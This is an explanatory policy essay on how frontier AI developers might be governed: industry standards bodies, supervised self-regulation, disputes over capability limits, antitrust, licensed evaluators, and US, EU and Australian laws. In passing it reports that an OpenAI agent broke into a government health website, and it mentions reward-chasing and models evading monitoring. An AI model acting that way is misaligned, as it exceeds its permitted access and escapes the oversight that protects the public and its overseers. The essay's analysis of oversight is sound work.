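Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August, but he remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). By then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken up a version of his idea. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had originally wanted federal supervision. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported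 that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the tentative name for a body proposed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would punish a member. The companies had not decided whether it would also test models itself, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*.

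The plan is very different without the supervisor. Stockbrokers cannot ignore FINRA, because federal law requires them to be members in order to trade, but a developer could leave the new authority. The chemical industry's experience suggests that a body reluctant to expel members achieves little.

Thomas would restore the missing parts through legislation. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum could fill that role, since every major American developer except xAI already belongs to it. Members' fees would pay for the staff, so the body could offer market salaries. FINRA raises $1.3 billion a year this way, almost as much as the budget of the agency that supervises it. The new AI agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how much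 government power a private body can exercise without supervision.

Suppose a new model scores above the body's limit on a test of biological knowledge. Under Thomas's plan, the developer would have to run a fixed set of further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to improve its safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The agency could go to court itself if the body did nothing.

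Thomas would give each member company a seat on the board alongside independent directors. There might be about a dozen members, so the body would need at least 13 independent directors to put the industry in a minority. Thomas asks only for a balance between the two groups, whereas the regulators of American stockbrokers must have an independent majority.

For now, the signatories of the White House Accord are writing their own standards. On December 3 they promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

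### Rivals negotiate a yardstick

A rule that applies to all AI developers needs a shared measure, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue publicly about what that measure should be.

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning.

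Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy on November 30 under which developers would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its models. OpenAI argued that it had lost ground by pausing in September, and that common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind.

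Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thought loss would make a poor limit. His main objection was that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from a Chinese technology news site, reproduced the figures he gave for OpenAI's older models:

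| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate their loss figures, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores.

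These are good objections to using loss by itself, but OpenAI had suggested combining it with other evaluations, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would use several measures, including benchmarks for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and reports from embedded auditors. He would also have companies wait before using a new model internally to develop its successor. This approach would be harder to cheat but would give the companies much more to argue about.

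The choice of measure helps decide which company has to slow down. A limit on loss first restrains the company with the best pretraining, while a limit on the finished model's capability could restrain a company that has got further with reinforcement learning. So neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a neutral judge of which measure is better, even if both are sincere.

Outsiders also cannot check the numbers. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, and Pachocki acknowledged that figures from different companies are difficult to compare, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Publishing the figures was still a concession. Pachocki wrote that it gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares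 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

The same problem affects promises that one company makes alone. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the new one. It conceded that something had probably moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is a small argument for legal duties, since even a critic found the company's claim more believable when lying could be penalised.

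### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Two developers who tell each other that a certain trick defeats their biological weapons filters are exchanging security information. An agreement not to release new models before March, however, limits what customers can buy, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. The agreement might save lives, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a safety motive does not automatically make it legal.

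Sharing incident reports and information about flaws in their models carries fairly little antitrust risk for AI developers. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and similar reasoning could apply here. The statement did not cover companies' plans or output, and common capability limits come much closer to those.

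Officials have shown little support for a special antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that real safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who holds that post now, invited any developer with a concrete concern to discuss it. The department was reportedly considering new guidance and already has a procedure for reviewing proposed collaborations in advance.

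Guidance would help, but it only describes what federal officials intend to do. A state or a private competitor could still sue, and a court would treat the guidance as persuasive but not binding. A developer could publish its own limit and hope that others copied it, as Pachocki suggested. American courts do not treat matching behaviour alone as an illegal agreement, but they do consider evidence such as a series of public invitations and replies.

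The suspicion has a basis in finance, where AI developers found their model for self-regulation. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. An industry body was supposed to supervise them. Thomas says the scandal is why the federal regulator later demanded more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

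A statute would remove most of the legal risk. FINRA can hold more than 3,000 competing firms to common standards because Congress wrote the arrangement into law. The unsupervised authority that the three AI companies are planning would lack this protection. Amodei wants Congress to go further and make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be making a deal with one another, so antitrust law would hardly apply. Mowshowitz reported in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presented his proposals as a minimum and opposed broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones.

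### Licensed evaluators

California has started by regulating the evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and the other creating a registry of evaluators. An IVO is a private evaluator that a government has licensed or recognised to check AI developers.

Newsom left the harder questions to a group of experts. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the group was to recommend in November whether companies should have to let evaluators work inside them, and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* called a "California AI Report" "excellent", apparently referring to the group's report. The group's recommendations won't bind any developer unless the state acts on them.

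A licence can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the risk of losing it gives the others a reason to report honestly. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, and a developer that provides $2 million of it threatens to leave unless it gets a favourable report. If the evaluator would lose its licence, and so all $10 million, when caught giving a false report, honesty is the better financial choice whenever the chance of being caught is above 20%. Someone therefore has to check the reports, as the unannounced rechecks in Gujarat were meant to ensure.

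The conflict of interest remains because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they check. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared this arrangement to the bond-rating business before 2008. She suggested that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and that evaluators publish their results so that others can judge the work.

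Several proposals would give companies an incentive to seek licensed evaluation. Under SB 813, a California bill that Thomas discussed in April 2026, a state commission would license evaluators, and the companies they verified would get some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objected that a voluntary scheme cannot stop companies from racing. In another proposal, a company could avoid direct regulation by joining one of several certified private bodies. Members would have a strong reason to watch one another, because they would all lose this protection if one member's lapse led the government to decertify the body. That incentive would be weaker in a body with only two or three members.

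Under a third proposal, the government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private evaluators to check whether developers achieve them. Thomas thought this would duplicate work, because officials would have to run their own tests to know whether the evaluators were right. The objection seems too strong, because officials may need to repeat only a sample of the tests. In a trial in Gujarat, researchers repeated a fifth of pollution auditors' readings, and false reports fell sharply.

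The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would make frontier developers embed outside evaluators in their development work. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill in September. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote that month. It has not become law. OpenAI's support fits the theory that a company worried about its rivals should prefer a rule that binds every company.

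Compulsory access would stop companies from refusing to take part, but it would not by itself make them act on the evaluators' findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that companies would also have to be required to fix the deficiencies, and that evaluators would need a way to tell people outside the company about a failed check.

### Duties written into law

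California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish staff who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state.

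These laws let a state enforce a developer's promises, but the developer still writes most of them. A developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. In the earlier example, releasing a model a month early was worth $100 million, so a company would release early even if it were certain to be fined.

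SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, and many used far less. The law can still cover Anthropic as a company if it has trained any model above that threshold, but duties tied to the release of a frontier model could fail to apply to most of what Anthropic sells. Kaplan found the same problem with loss, which is easy to measure but stopped tracking what models can do. SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027.

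The European Union's threshold is a tenth of that amount. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, so its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they search properly and cannot find anyone qualified.

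The EU's code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that follow it also choose their own evaluators. But the European Commission has powers that no American state has. It can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual sales. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

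Australia announced its own plan on November 10, after learning that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website in June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The planned law would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and maintain security controls, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce the rules, and the country's AI Safety Institute would provide technical knowledge. The prime minister called Australia "the first mover in this space", according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press story. The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover, how large the penalties would be or when the law would take effect.

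Public institutes can also test models without a law. Britain's institute has built some of the hardest tests in use, but it depends on companies to give it access. Prothom Alo reported that people involved in planning the industry's own body doubted whether the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had the technical capacity and money to test the most advanced models. Their role gave them an incentive to say so.

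In the Paris call for AI safety and security, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce the declaration.

Courts can also set rules. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, had barely begun by early December. It could let the state demand OpenAI's internal records and question its staff under oath, which no evaluator has had the power to do. But a judgment would come long after the incidents and would directly bind only OpenAI.

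Lawsuits can make companies' incident reports less candid, just as they can evaluators' reports. Australia's official review of the health website incident recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Aviation regulators have long offered pilots similar protections.

### Who would decide what

| Design | Writes the standard | Chooses the evaluator | Pays | Sees the results | Can stop a release |
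|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | The body | The body, which tests models with federal agencies | Mostly the industry | The body and the agencies testing with it | The body, once passing is compulsory |
| The companies' planned authority | The authority | Undecided, though it would certify auditors | Not announced | Not announced | No announced power |
| Thomas's supervised body | The body, with the agency's approval | The body, or companies under its rules | Developers, through fees | The body, with the agency able to step in | The body or the agency |
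| California's verification laws | The state, for evaluators | The company | The company | The company first | Nobody |
| State transparency laws | The company, on subjects the law lists | Nobody before 2028; Illinois then requires an independent audit | The company | The public sees frameworks; the state gets incident reports | Nobody in advance |
| EU AI Act and code | The EU, with detail left to companies' frameworks | The company; the Commission can also appoint its own | The company, for its own evaluators | The Commission | The Commission |

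Of the arrangements already in law, only the European one lets a public authority both choose its own evaluator and withdraw a model. But the Commission has to decide to use those powers, and an ordinary release under the code still relies on the assessment of an evaluator that the company chose. Hassabis's plan would address this by having the body do the testing, but for an unknown period the body could not stop a release.

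### Objections to rules, and how well the replies work

**The industry will capture the rule-maker.** Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggested that this sidesteps the charge. The exemption does protect universities and most start-ups. But the body would also choose the benchmarks that define the frontier, and a growing rival would come under its rules just as it began to threaten the companies that helped write them.

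Thomas replied that industry can capture any scheme, including the present one, in which companies lobby in private, and that a formal body would at least have to publish its rules and take comments from outsiders. This is a fair defence of a supervised body, but it doesn't apply to an unsupervised one. Even a supervisor can come to depend on the industry for information, as Boeing's did. Thomas admitted that a body with a dozen powerful members would need stronger checks than one with thousands of stockbrokers, including protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene.

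Governments do not understand the technology, and rigid pay scales make it hard for them to hire people who do. Industry fees could cover higher salaries, and Thomas would have companies lend safety researchers to the committees that write the audit rules. The British institute shows that a state can build a capable testing team. A regulator only has to recognise when a company's safety argument is bad, which is easier than building a frontier model, although the company will usually know more about where the weak points are.

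**Law is too slow.** In American finance, an industry body's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the supervising agency then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes usually take a few months, which is still far quicker than Congress. An AI body could use the quick route to replace a test that every model now passes, but changes that companies dislike, such as a lower limit on acceptable risk, would go through the slower one.

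The objection that small companies cannot afford external audits is stronger against rules that cover every AI product, which none of the designs in the table proposes. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most intensive audits might cost several million dollars a year. A $5 million audit would take about 1% of the revenue of a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, which is noticeable but bearable, and companies below the threshold would pay nothing. Thomas added that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance costs would do little to keep out a new competitor.

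**Foreign rivals will carry on.** ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* saw no obvious reason for Chinese developers to heed an American body, apart from wanting to sell in the United States. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country. Access to a large market is a real incentive for a company that sells a service, but a weak one for a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, because the model will spread whether or not American companies are allowed to offer it. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months such models could have dangerous abilities that no government could control.

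Domestic rules would still reduce the danger from the companies at the frontier, which are now American, and would make it easier to ask other countries for similar rules. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international system for evaluating commercial AI would be very hard to create before the United States had a domestic one. But if a strict national rule slowed American developers for long enough, the frontier could move elsewhere. How long that would take depends on how far behind their rivals are, so a sensible law would let the regulator adjust the delays it imposes as the gap changed. In September, Elon Musk instead suggested that American and leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release.

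**The state would gain too much power over AI.** A government that can block dangerous models could also block a model to punish its developer, or demand special access in return for approval. The federal restrictions of June 2026 make this a practical worry. Axios reported that Anthropic had to spend two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models with no set procedure.

That happened without an AI regulator, so the lack of a law did not protect the companies from state power. A statute could limit that power by listing the grounds for stopping a release, setting a deadline for the decision and letting the company appeal. A stockbroker can challenge a FINRA penalty before FINRA itself, then the SEC, then a court. Appeals work less well for an AI developer, because a model can lose much of its commercial value before a court rules. An official could therefore punish a company with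 an order that was later overturned. This would be harder if the regulator had to publish its reasons at once and an independent evaluator had to confirm the finding within days.
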